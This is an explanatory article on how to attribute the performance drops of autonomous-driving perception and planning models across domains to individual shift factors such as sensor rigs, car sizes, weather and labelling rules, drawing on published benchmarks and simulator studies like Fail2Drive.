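# Attributing cross-domain driving model failures to individual shift factors

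## What a cross-domain drop is and what can cause it

A driving model is software, today usually a neural network, that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into outputs such as the positions of nearby cars or a steering command. Engineers fit the model to recorded or simulated driving, and it tends to work best on more driving of the same kind. The model's score often falls in another country or on a car with its sensors in different places, and this fall is called a cross-domain drop. Attributing the drop means finding out how much of it each difference between the two settings causes. The remedy depends on the cause, since a model that fails because of an unfamiliar sensor needs different data from one that fails because of unfamiliar cars.

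In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a car detector called PointRCNN on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear weather and daylight. They then tested it on data from Waymo, the American self-driving company, covering Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On their test of medium difficulty, the detector scored 68.9 out of 100 on German scenes but 12.3 on American ones. The American scenes were not simply too hard, since the same design scored 67.9 on them when trained on Waymo data.

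A domain is a set of driving data from the same location, with the same sensor rig, conditions and labelling rules. Here, KITTI is the source domain, which supplied the training data, and Waymo is the target domain, which supplied the test data.

### What the scores measure

PointRCNN uses only lidar data. A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times the echoes to produce a 3D point cloud. A 64-beam lidar sends out 64 beams at different vertical angles. The detector uses the points to predict a 3D box for each car, with a position, length, width, height and heading. Evaluators compare these boxes with the ones human annotators drew for the same scenes.

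The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Wang and colleagues count a car as found only if the IoU exceeds 0.7, which is stricter than it sounds. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) reports that the average car box measures 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.5 metres in KITTI and 4.6 by 2.1 by 1.7 metres in Waymo. If these two boxes have the same centre and face the same way, their IoU is about 0.57, so a detector that confuses the two sizes gets no credit for the car even when it locates the centre perfectly.

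Each predicted box has a confidence value. As evaluators lower the minimum confidence, the detector finds more of the real objects, but usually a larger share of its boxes is wrong. Average precision (AP) is the share of boxes that are correct (precision), averaged over a range of values for the share of real objects found (recall), and mAP is the mean of AP over object classes. The overlap required for a box to count as correct can vary by class. *ParisLuco3D* (Sanchez, Soum-Fontez et al., 2023) requires 0.7 for four-wheeled vehicles, 0.5 for two-wheeled ones and 0.3 for pedestrians.

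AP measures a model's performance on recordings. A model that steers and brakes needs a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, where each decision changes the model's next input. The simplest closed-loop measure is the success rate, which *SafeDrive* (2026) defines as the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination within the time limit and without an infraction. The driving score gives partial credit by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, but it can reward the wrong behavior. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) blocked a road with two parked cars. A model that forced its way through averaged 52.2, while the models that properly stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

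The choice of score affects how harmful a factor looks. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs ordinary simulated routes with versions that add an unfamiliar element. The added elements lowered the driving score of TCP, an older camera-only model, by 0.8% and its success rate on the same routes by 19.7%.

### The factors that can differ

A shift factor is one nameable difference between source and target. Six kinds come up again and again.

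The most obvious cause is a change in sensor type or mounting. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz et al., 2025) compares detectors on the same simulated scenes recorded with two camera setups, one placed as on an SUV and the other half a metre lower with the cameras closer together, as on a subcompact. When tested on the subcompact views, the detector StreamPETR scored 17.3 mAP if it had been trained on the SUV views and 52.7 if it had been trained on the subcompact views. The gap was much smaller for another detector, BEVFormer, which scored 50.8 and 61.1. The size of the drop therefore depends on the model as well as the shift factor.

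Object size differs between countries because people buy different cars. Wang and colleagues note that the best-selling vehicle in Germany is the Volkswagen Golf, a compact car about four metres long, while in the United States it is the Ford F-Series, a truck about five metres long. A sensor captures only one side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest of its shape from the cars in its training data.

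Road layout changes where objects appear relative to the sensor. Soum-Fontez and colleagues compare KITTI's wide suburban roads with the narrow streets of ONCE, a Chinese dataset, where other cars pass much closer to the sensor.

Light and weather considerably affect cameras. In closed-loop tests of vision-based driving, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports an average loss of about 31% when day becomes night and about 7% when dry weather becomes rain. Lidar supplies its own light, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues call the effect of night on it negligible, though fog can weaken or block the returning pulses.

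Behaviour covers what other road users do. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares road-test data from one week to the next and finds, among other changes, a rise in large vehicles cutting in.

Unlike the other causes, labelling rules can change a score when nothing in the street has changed. Sanchez and colleagues note that Waymo's annotators do not label parked bicycles, so when a detector trained on another dataset correctly finds one, it counts as a false positive. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch for cyclists. Waymo puts rider and bicycle in one box, while Cityscapes, a German street dataset, boxes them separately. The target dataset's rules affect only the scoring, but the source dataset's rules also shape the model, because it learns to draw boxes the way the source annotators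 did.

### Why a table of scores cannot name the cause

Researchers often test a model on several public datasets and report the results in a table. The scores below, from Wang and colleagues, are all for PointRCNN trained on KITTI and evaluated on the same medium-difficulty test.

| Test data | Place | Lidar | Rain | Night | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | one 64-beam | no | no | 68.9 |
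| Lyft | Palo Alto | one 40- or 64-beam, two 40-beam | no | no | 33.7 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | two 32-beam, stacked | no | yes | 22.3 |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | one 64-beam, four 200-beam | yes | yes | 12.3 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | one 32-beam | yes | yes | 8.3 |

In the table, the detector does best on the dataset with neither rain nor night, next best on the one with night alone, and worst on the two with both. Night is almost certainly not the cause, because this detector uses no camera images and lidar works in the dark. Rain might do some harm, but the places, lidars and cars also differ between datasets, and with only four targets, such an ordering can easily arise by chance.

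Part of the problem is that each row gives only one number, which mixes the effects of at least four or five differences. Adding a dataset adds another number and another combination of differences. A regression could separate the effects in principle, but it would need many more datasets than factors, and in its simplest form it would also need the effects to be additive. People who build controlled tests have made the same complaint. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-CS Dataset*, object that the usual cross-dataset test changes the scenes and the sensor at once, and Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, say the same of camera rigs.

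A model's performance can drop sharply even between similar datasets. Sanchez and colleagues recorded a dataset in central Paris with the same model of lidar as nuScenes, which was also recorded in a city, and designed their labels to match the nuScenes classes. But their lidar sat unusually high, about 3.7 metres above the ground, and turned at half the speed, and the country was different. A detector called PointPillars scored 35.3 mAP on nuScenes but only 10.9 in Paris. Whether a change to the input helps or hurts can also depend on the task. Adding the strength of each laser echo lowered the detector's Paris score to 2.5, but it raised the Paris score of a model that classifies every lidar point from 32.3 to 37.4 on that task's own measure.

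A difference between datasets also doesn't show what caused it. Soum-Fontez and colleagues count an average of 424 lidar points per car in ONCE and 253 in KITTI, even though ONCE's lidar has 40 beams and KITTI's has 64. They attribute the higher count to narrow streets, which bring the cars closer. A gap in points per car could thus come from the sensor, the roads, or both acting in opposite directions. Similarly, Waymo's larger average car length may partly reflect what annotators counted as a car, since Waymo uses a single vehicle class for cars, trucks and buses.

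Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, with an example from music streaming. Recorded listening can fall because subscribers listen less, or because a faulty database operation fills in zeros. The records look alike, but the subscribers are more likely to leave only in the first case.

The size of a cross-domain drop also depends on the direction of transfer. Soum-Fontez and colleagues tested a detector called CenterPoint in both directions between KITTI and ONCE. On ONCE, the KITTI-trained version scored 9.9 mAP and the ONCE-trained version scored 60.2, a loss of 50.3 points. On KITTI, the ONCE-trained version scored 43.0 and the KITTI-trained version scored 47.4, a loss of 4.4 points. The losses are unequal even though the two datasets differ in the same ways in both directions. Some of that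 asymmetry comes from the test, which leaves out medium and large vehicles when KITTI is the target because KITTI has no labels for them.

### The question as a counterfactual

To attribute a drop to one factor, we need to know what the score would be if only that factor changed. Gerstenecker and colleagues apply this to a single scene, asking whether the same model would still give way if an animal stood where the pedestrian is and everything else in the scene stayed the same.

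*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a definition, in which *v(S)* is the score of a fixed model on data where the factors in the set *S* take their target values and all others keep their source values. When *S* is empty, *v(S)* is the source score, and when *S* contains every factor, it is the target score. A cross-dataset table contains only these two scores, but attribution also needs some of the scores for sets that contain only some of the factors.

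One can isolate a factor *j* by adding it to the source, which lowers the score by *v*(none) − *v*(*j* alone), or by removing it from the target, which raises the score by *v*(all except *j*) − *v*(all). These two amounts can differ. Suppose a camera detector scores 70 in its home city, 60 there at night, 55 there by day with the cameras mounted lower, and 30 with both changes. Adding night to the source lowers the score by 10 points, while removing night from the target raises it by 25. The 15-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the two changes together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

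Both numbers are correct, but they suit different decisions. A company that plans to extend its daytime service into the night needs the first, while a team whose cars already run at night with the lower cameras, and which can fix only one problem, needs the second. Studies differ in which number they measure and often don't specify it, and this alone can make two studies disagree about a factor.

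"Only this factor" also needs careful definition, because changing one factor can change another. Narrow streets bring cars closer to the lidar, and closer cars return more points. A tester who narrows the street will therefore measure a different effect depending on whether they let the distances change or hold them fixed. Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that data alone cannot settle such questions. A model predicts *Y* as φ times *X*. In one case *Y* causes *X*, and the mean of *Y* moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other *X* causes *Y*, and the mean of *X* moves from μ₁ to μ₂. The model's average squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases, but the change should be attributed to *Y* in the first and to *X* in the second, so the tester has to know the causal direction already.

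Researchers have five main ways to obtain the missing in-between scores. In a simulator, they can replay a scene with one thing altered, as Bader and colleagues do with 14 camera rigs, five of which differ from a base rig in only one respect. Re-simulation generates the data that a different sensor would have recorded in the same scene; Fang and colleagues generate each scene for six lidars. A swap replaces one property of real data, labels or predictions with its value from the other domain, for instance by giving each detected car its true size. Comparing cities that one fleet recorded with the same sensors varies the place while keeping the hardware constant. Statistical decomposition reweights recorded examples to estimate the in-between scores, then divides the drop among the factors. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza,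 Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) uses it to separate the effect of how a scan was acquired from the effect of who annotated it, a problem similar to separating sensors from labelling rules in driving. The method needs no new recordings, but it requires assumptions about which variables affect which others.

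## Choosing the baseline for the drop

The drop is a baseline score minus the source-trained model's score on target data. The baseline can be the same model's score on source data or a target-trained model's score on target data, and the two can give quite different drops. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, compared two lidar layouts in the same region of Japan under the same labelling rules. Their taxi had a 128-beam lidar on the roof with several 16-beam ones around it, and their bus had lidars at its front, rear and front corners. A detector trained on taxi data scored 58.6 mAP on taxi data and 53.1 on bus data, a drop of 5.5 points. A detector trained on bus data scored 62.0 on bus data, so the drop is 8.9 points with that score as the baseline.

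A company's scores would drop by 5.5 points if it installed its taxi model on a bus unchanged. It could gain 8.9 points on the bus by training on bus data instead.

### The four scores

Training one model on each domain and testing both models on both domains gives four scores, which fit in a train-by-test table.

| | Tested on source | Tested on target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on source | *SS* | *ST* |
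| Trained on target | *TS* | *TT* |

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, a study of language models, call *SS* − *ST* the source drop and *TT* − *ST* the target drop. The first contains the second:

*SS* − *ST* = (*SS* − *TT*) + (*TT* − *ST*)

The first bracket is the difficulty loss, the part of the drop that remains even for a model trained on the target, because the target is harder or its sensor captures less. The second is the mismatch loss, the part caused by training on source data instead of target data. For Wang and colleagues' German-trained detector on American scenes, the difficulty loss is 1.0 point (68.9 − 67.9) and the mismatch loss is 55.6 (67.9 − 12.3), so the choice of baseline hardly matters. For the taxi detector on the bus, the difficulty loss is −3.4 because the bus data is easier for a detector trained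 on it than the taxi data is for the taxi detector. The drop from the source baseline therefore understates the mismatch loss by 3.4 points.

The remaining score, *TS*, is for the transfer in the other direction. Soum-Fontez and colleagues' losses of 50.3 points from KITTI to ONCE and 4.4 from ONCE to KITTI used target baselines. With source baselines, the same four scores give losses of 37.5 and 17.2, which are much closer together. Both pairs add up to 54.7 because the difficulty loss in one direction is the negative of the difficulty loss in the other. Calderon and colleagues note that in any complete table, the average source drop over all ordered pairs of domains equals the average target drop. The choice of baseline matters when explaining one particular transfer.

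The choice of baseline also matters for attribution. The function *v(S)* from Zhang and colleagues scores one fixed model, so the total divided among the factors is the source drop, which includes the difficulty of the target domain. To find which factors cause the mismatch, a tester has to train a second model for each combination of factors and subtract the fixed model's score from the second model's.

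### Two lidars on one car

Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, filled all four cells with real recordings. Their car carried high-resolution Hesai Pandar64P lidars and low-resolution Velodyne VLP-32C lidars, alternating on the roof, and recorded with both at once, so the streets, weather and road users were the same and only the lidar differed. The car drove 7,800 km through six European countries, including 33 cities, on highways, country roads and city streets, by day and night, in good and bad weather. The experiments used about 13,100 frames (single lidar snapshots) with about 432,000 labelled boxes.

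The team trained two versions of a detector based on PIXOR, which finds objects in a top-down view of the lidar points. Each version was trained on one lidar type, with the same initial random weights and settings, and tested on both types. The paper gives only ratios between AP scores, so the table below shows relative scores, with the score for high-resolution training and low-resolution testing set to 100. The last column gives the average number of lidar points per object at which the detector finds half of the objects.

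| Training lidar | Test lidar | Relative AP | Points per object for 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution | High-resolution | 125 | 62 |
| High-resolution | Low-resolution | 100 | 98 |
| Low-resolution | Low-resolution | 106 | 70 |
| Low-resolution | High-resolution | about 117 | 72 |

Richter and colleagues distinguish an "inference gap", the difference in one detector's performance on two test lidars, from a "training gap", the difference between two detectors' performance on the same test lidar. The inference gap is a source drop, so it includes both difficulty and mismatch, while the training gap is only the mismatch loss.

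Moving the detector trained on high-resolution data to the low-resolution lidar lowers its score from 125 to 100. A detector trained on the low-resolution lidar reaches only 106, so difficulty accounts for 19 of the 25 lost points and mismatch for 6. Retraining would recover about a quarter of the loss. Mismatch can also be the larger part. For the camera detector DETR3D in Embacher and colleagues' simulated move from SUV to subcompact views, difficulty accounts for 5.5 points and mismatch for 16.4.

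In the reverse direction, the detector trained on low-resolution data improves from 106 to about 117, or 11%, when tested on the better lidar. A team that checked only the source baseline would see no problem. But a detector trained on the better lidar scores 125, about 7% more, so the mismatch still lowers the score, but the easier data raises it by more. Calderon and colleagues call this the "unobserved" scenario, in which the source drop is negative and the target drop is positive. A denser lidar does not always help an unadapted detector. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, one trained with 16 beams fell from 47.6 to 17.4 mAP when tested with 64.

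Points per object help explain the pattern, since detection depends on how many points an object returns and how many the detector needs. At the same distance, an object returns more points to the high-resolution lidar, which makes the test easier for either detector. Training on the wrong lidar raises the number needed from 62 to 72 on the high-resolution lidar and from 70 to 98 on the low-resolution one. The detector trained on low-resolution data needs about the same number on both (70 and 72), so its 11% gain comes from receiving more points. However, AP losses are not proportional to the increase in points needed. Mismatch adds 28 points on the low-resolution lidar and 10 on the high-resolution one, but the relative AP losses are almost equal.

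The two lidar types alternated on the roof, so the high-resolution ones covered two diagonally opposite areas around the car especially well. When the team held the detector fixed and changed the test lidar, high resolution helped most in those two areas. When it held the test lidar fixed and changed the detector, matched training helped evenly around the car. This also supports the reading that difficulty depends on the number of points, while mismatch does not.

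The study reports no repeated training runs, so chance may account for some of the 6% and 7% mismatches, and the difference between them means little. The two lidars also differ in field of view, so the results reflect a change of product, not just a change in resolution. In initial experiments on weather, Richter and colleagues found the same pattern, where the inference gap depends on points per object but the training gap does not.

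### A hard target or an unfamiliar one

Two target domains can show the same drop from the source baseline for different reasons. *CCF* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a lidar-camera detector on 226 clear daytime nuScenes scenes from Singapore, then tested it in rain, at night and in Boston. The detector scored 68.2 mAP on source data. The paper also trained a reference version on the full nuScenes training set, which covers all of these conditions.

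| Target | Source-trained mAP | Reference mAP | Source drop | Difficulty loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 44.7 | 72.9 | 23.5 | −4.7 | 28.2 |
| Night | 44.2 | 46.9 | 24.0 | 21.3 | 2.7 |
| Boston | 50.6 | 73.6 | 17.6 | −5.4 | 23.0 |

Rain and night lower the driving model's score by almost the same number of points. Broader training data removes the whole loss in rain but hardly any of it at night, so a team choosing what to record next would gain far more from recording in rain.

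The night row needs a correction, however, because the night scenes contain no trailers, construction vehicles or buses, and Wu and colleagues still average over all ten classes. If each missing class counts as zero, no detector can score above 70 at night. Averaging over the seven remaining classes raises the reference score to 67.0 and the source-trained score to 63.1. This removes nearly all of the apparent difficulty and increases the mismatch loss only to 3.9. Night remains hard for camera-only detectors even after this correction. PETR, a camera model trained on the full set, scores 37.0 overall and 17.2 at night, or 24.6 over seven classes.

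Difficulty also depends on the model. In *Harder or Different?*, Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) apply the same split to detectors of faked speech, calling the two parts the "hardness gap" and the "difference gap". When they cut the test clips from 8 seconds to a quarter of a second, RawNet2's error rate rose by 33.4 percentage points, of which 30.4 were due to difficulty. WhisperDF's rose by 25.1, of which only 8.4 were due to difficulty. The test clips were equally short for both detectors, so how much harder a target is can only be measured for a particular model. They also trained each model five times, and for RawNet2 on one of the other datasets the difficulty loss was −0.6 with a standard deviation of 7, so a split based on single runs can get even the sign wrong.

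The two losses need different remedies. Müller and colleagues argue that larger models may reduce difficulty but will do little for mismatch, which requires different training data or features that transfer better. In driving, a better sensor can also reduce difficulty, as the high-resolution lidar did.

Studies that report only source drops tend to attribute the drop to training, though part of it comes from a harder test. Calderon and colleagues measured over 14,000 domain shifts across seven language tasks. For models they trained on the source domain, the difference in difficulty explained 27% to 96% of the variation in the source drop, depending on the task, but only 2% to 60% of the variation in the target drop. This is partly because the source drop includes the difference in difficulty by definition. Still, they recommend reporting both drops, or the target drop if only one is possible.

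### Points or percentages

An absolute drop is the number of points lost, and a relative drop divides that number by the baseline. The two can rank models differently. At night, Wu and colleagues' detector loses 24.0 points from a baseline of 68.2, or 35%, while the lidar-only detector FSDv2 loses 23.0 from 59.6, or 39%. Absolute drops can also make a weak model look robust, since a model that starts at 20 points cannot lose 30.

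Percentages also depend on which score is the denominator. Richter and colleagues' "+25%" is relative to the lower score, and the same change is a 20% drop from the higher score.

Absolute points are useful for dividing a drop among causes because they add up. In Richter and colleagues' 25-point drop, difficulty accounts for 19 points and mismatch for 6. In relative terms, the score falls by 15.2% from 125 to 106 and then by 5.7% from 106 to 100. These percentages do not sum to the overall 20% because the second is calculated from the already reduced score. Instead, the factors 0.848 and 0.943 multiply to 0.80. Without the original AP scores, we cannot calculate how many AP points are lost to the low-resolution lidar, but the shares of about three quarters and one quarter hold whatever those scores were.

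Both forms still depend on the metric. *SimFuse3D* (2026), a method for adapting detectors without target labels, lists a target-trained model as the reference, as is usual in adaptation research. For cars, from nuScenes to KITTI, the source-trained detector scores 38.9 and the target-trained one 82.5 when the test compares full 3D boxes. When it compares only the boxes' outlines from above, the scores are 65.0 and 89.0. The mismatch loss is therefore 43.7 points, or 53%, for full boxes and 24.0 points, or 27%, for outlines.

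### Without a target-trained model

A target-trained model needs enough labeled target data for a fair comparison. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying domain shift, recommends keeping the test data fixed and matching the size of the two training sets. Otherwise the mismatch loss also reflects the amount of training data. Wu and colleagues' reference model had about three times as many training scenes as their source-trained one, so some of the 28.2 points in rain may come from the extra data. Tanaka and colleagues' comparison had the opposite imbalance, with about 21,000 taxi frames and 13,000 bus frames, so their 8.9 points may be too low.

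Few target datasets are large enough to match the source, so *WILDS* often substitutes a model trained on a mixture. It replaces some source examples with target examples, keeping the total constant, and tests on the target alone. This model has to fit both domains, so it may score lower than one trained only on target data and understate the drop. Adding target data without removing source data can instead overstate the drop. Tanaka and colleagues' detector trained on all the taxi and bus data scored 64.5 on the bus, which would put the mismatch loss at 11.4 points instead of 8.9.

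A small labelled sample may be enough to set the baseline. When Tanaka and colleagues continued training the taxi detector on a tenth of the bus data, it scored 61.8, almost the same as the 62.0 from training only on the full bus data. When they used labels produced by another model instead, the detector scored 52.0, below the 53.1 it scored without any adaptation. Using 52.0 as the baseline would have made the mismatch loss negative.

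Sometimes the source baseline is a reasonable stand-in. *WILDS* uses it for wildlife photographs from many camera traps. It divides the traps at random between training and test, so neither group should be harder. A driving equivalent would be many similar neighbourhoods divided at random. If the shift is from one city to another, or from one lidar to another, we can't assume that the two are equally hard.

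Without any target labels for training, the source drop can still bound the mismatch loss if one knows which domain is harder. When the target is harder, the difficulty loss is positive, so the mismatch loss can be at most the source drop. When the target is easier, the source drop is a lower bound instead. For the move to the low-resolution lidar, the upper bound is 25 on Richter and colleagues' scale, and the actual mismatch loss was 6. For the move to the high-resolution lidar, the lower bound is −11, which is too far below the actual loss of about 8 to be informative.

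## Changing one factor at a time in a simulator

A simulator can replay the same drive with a single change, so it can produce the in-between scores that attribution needs. The tester chooses a set of routes and fixes the traffic, weather, sensors and random seed (the number that sets the simulator's random choices). The model drives each route with and without the factor under test. The tester repeats both drives, subtracts the score with the factor from the score without it in each pair, and averages the differences. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the result is *v*(none) − *v*(*j* alone), the effect of adding factor *j* to the source.

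Changing only one factor in a simulator requires checking the resulting scene. Bulat and colleagues placed objects in and beside the lane in CARLA, an open-source simulator that many closed-loop studies use. Of 23 candidate objects, seven passed every advance check but tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. When the team moved oncoming cars closer together, the cars at the tightest setting crashed into each other before the tested car arrived. The team dropped that setting and measured the actual gaps between cars in the others.

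Traffic can also respond to the tested model. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out at a time that depends on the tested car's speed. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) points out that a model that brakes early delays this event and meets a situation it never saw in training. The two drives in a pair can therefore differ in later events even though they start out the same. These differences count as part of the factor's effect if they result from the model's response to that factor.

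### Why pairs reduce noise

Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, then diverged. The scores from a single pair of runs could therefore differ by 21.5 points even if the changed factor had no effect.

Pairing removes the part of the noise that both drives share. Some routes are hard with or without the factor, and subtracting within pairs cancels this. The formula in Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, puts the variance of the average difference over *n* pairs at

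(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / *n*

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the scores with and without the factor, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair. For unrelated drives, ρ is zero.

In Fail2Drive, for example, a model called Orion succeeded on 52% of 100 ordinary routes and 46% of their altered versions. Assuming one run per route, the standard error of that 6-point difference would be 7.1 points if results on the ordinary and altered routes were uncorrelated. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 3.2 points, the same as for uncorrelated results on five times as many routes.

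Pairing doesn't reduce noise when the correlation is zero, and it adds noise when the correlation is negative. Sharma found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulator, but they may be lower in driving, where an early crash can send the altered drive down a different course, after which the shared seed matters much less. Pairing also has almost no noise to cancel when the ordinary route is so easy that every run scores about 100.

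A tester can measure the remaining noise by running the comparison without changing any factor. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes an accidental case of this in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. A calibration step that was meant to be tested never took effect, so both sets of runs used the same method. The two sets' rates of catastrophic failure still differed by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 percentage points at the three levels of difficulty, and not always in the same direction.

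Training also adds variation. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), training the same model 12 times with different seeds changed its success rate by up to 42% in dense traffic. A paired test of one trained copy avoids this variation, but its result applies only to that copy. To draw conclusions about a model design, the tester has to repeat the comparison on several trained copies.

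An average can also hide opposite effects on different routes. SimLingo is a model that writes a comment on the scene before it acts. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it repeatedly with the comments switched on and off. The comments helped on 14.5% of routes, hurt on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

### How much night equals how much rain

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* reports losses of about 31% from night and 7% from rain, each measured at particular settings of darkness and rain. The two have no common unit, so we can't say that the shifts were equally strong. Heavier rain or a better-lit night could make rain the larger loss.

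Bulat and colleagues' experiments show how this can happen even with factors measured in metres. They narrowed the gap between two parked cars and, in a separate scene, moved a vending machine further into the lane. HiP-AD, a model with six cameras, passed cleanly in at least half of its runs as long as the gap was no narrower than about 2.51 m or the vending machine intruded no more than about 0.60 m. A tester who chose a 2.4 m gap and a 0.5 m intrusion would conclude that HiP-AD's main weakness is narrow gaps. With a 2.8 m gap and a 0.65 m intrusion, the tester would conclude that it is intruding objects.

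Testing only the mildest and strongest settings isn't enough either. With a vending machine and two waste bins in the scene, the model TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs. The refusals began at the mildest settings, where nothing stood in the lane, and TFv6 passed cleanly every time only at the deepest intrusion. Bulat and colleagues suggest that it reacts to the clutter rather than the blocked space.

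For attribution, the simulated level of a factor should match its level in the target domain. If the target city mostly has drizzle, a simulated cloudburst will overstate how much of the drop in performance comes from rain. Where conditions vary, the tester can run several levels and weight each by how often it occurs there. SHIFT, a synthetic dataset that Sun, Segu and colleagues published in 2022, was an early resource for such graded tests. It varies cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic density, and some of its drives change conditions gradually.

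### Fail2Drive

Fail2Drive applies the paired procedure to 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, all in one large town. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points and traffic. The unfamiliar elements fall into 17 classes, from animals crossing in place of pedestrians to a wall blocking the road. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models with three seeds each, along with a rule-based driver that reads the true state of the simulation.

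The results include the success rate (SR), the driving score (DS) and a combined score. The combined score is the harmonic mean of SR and DS, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), so it is low if either one is low. The changes below are relative to each model's score on the ordinary routes.

| Model | Input | Success, ordinary routes (%) | Success, altered routes (%) | Change in success | Change in combined score |
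|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% | −23.1% |
| TF++ | camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% | −25.0% |
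| Rule-based driver | true simulator state | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% | −1.7% |

The seven learned models lose 22.8% of their success rate on average, or 15.0 percentage points. The rule-based driver loses almost nothing, so nearly all the altered routes are solvable. However, its makers extended its rules to cover these scenarios, so we can't judge from its small loss how hard the routes are for a learned model. Such a driver is also an imperfect check on solvability. In Bulat and colleagues' vending-machine test, a related rule-based driver hit the machine in all 36 runs, although there was always enough room to pass.

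Gerstenecker and colleagues compared types of change using only the four models with combined scores above 70 on ordinary routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0.

| Type of change | Example of an ordinary route | Its altered version | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | empty road | fully blocked road, where the car must wait | −53.6% |
| Steering around obstacles | normally parked car | car parked at an odd angle | −33.6% |
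| Braking | pedestrian crosses | animal crosses | −7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | empty road | roadworks beside the lane | −4.4% |

Percentages become erratic for the weaker models. UniAD's combined score for steering around obstacles rises by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13.

The 53.6% and 7.2% losses do not reflect equal amounts of unfamiliarity. In the braking example, the car must brake for something crossing the road on both routes, and only its appearance and shape change. In three of the four behaviour classes, the ordinary route has no special event, so the altered route adds a new task as well as an unfamiliar sight. The drop therefore reflects both added difficulty and mismatch with the training data, and separating them would require a comparison with models trained on the altered routes. The benchmark's rules forbid such training because the benchmark is meant to test generalization.

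An empty road is a good control for the roadworks beside the lane. The model should carry on as before, so any slowing or swerving is a reaction to something irrelevant.

Some of the most informative tests make smaller changes. Removing the main warning sign from a roadworks scene lowers TF++'s combined score from 33.2 to 0, while SimLingo's falls from 75.7 to 56.1 in the altered roadworks scenes. Removing the cones and leaving only the sign lowers PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0. The roadworks still block the lane, but the models have learned to respond to particular parts of them, which changing the whole scene at once would not reveal.

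The effect of an unfamiliar object also depends on where it stands. In Fail2Drive, unfamiliar objects that block the lane lower the four stronger models' combined scores to between 11 and 23. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 different objects half a metre into the lane, with about 8 m of free space beside them. All six drivers they tested passed 12 of the objects cleanly in every run, and the only failures involved a vending machine and a plastic chair. The two studies use different scenes, but the contrast suggests that an object's identity matters more when the car has to steer around it.

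### A planner that needs no perception

Most driving models have to detect objects and then decide how to drive, so either step could cause a failure. PlanT 2.0 only decides how to drive, because the simulator gives it the true position, size, heading and speed of nearby objects, along with a coarse road map. On ordinary routes it has the best combined score of the seven learned models, 86.4, but on altered routes its score falls to 64.8, below that of TF++. Perception errors cannot explain this 25% loss.

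This does not show how much of TF++'s 16.5% loss comes from planning, because TF++ plans differently. To measure that, a tester would have to feed true object positions into TF++'s own planning stage. PlanT 2.0's starting score may also be higher because its training data included drives in the town. Without those drives, its score on a separate set of routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4.

True object positions also leave out parts of the scene. PlanT 2.0 receives no information about fences, and it repeatedly scrapes along them when oncoming cars force it towards the edge of the road. Some of its failures may therefore come from missing input rather than poor decisions.

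PlanT 2.0 is easy to test one change at a time because its input is a list of objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues (2025) froze a moment in a drive, edited the list and looked at the path or speed the model then planned. When they moved roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane or the roadside, the model still planned a detour around them. When they removed the cones, it planned to drive straight into the warning sign. The later closed-loop result, a drop in score from 100 to 0, confirms that these planning errors matter for actual driving.

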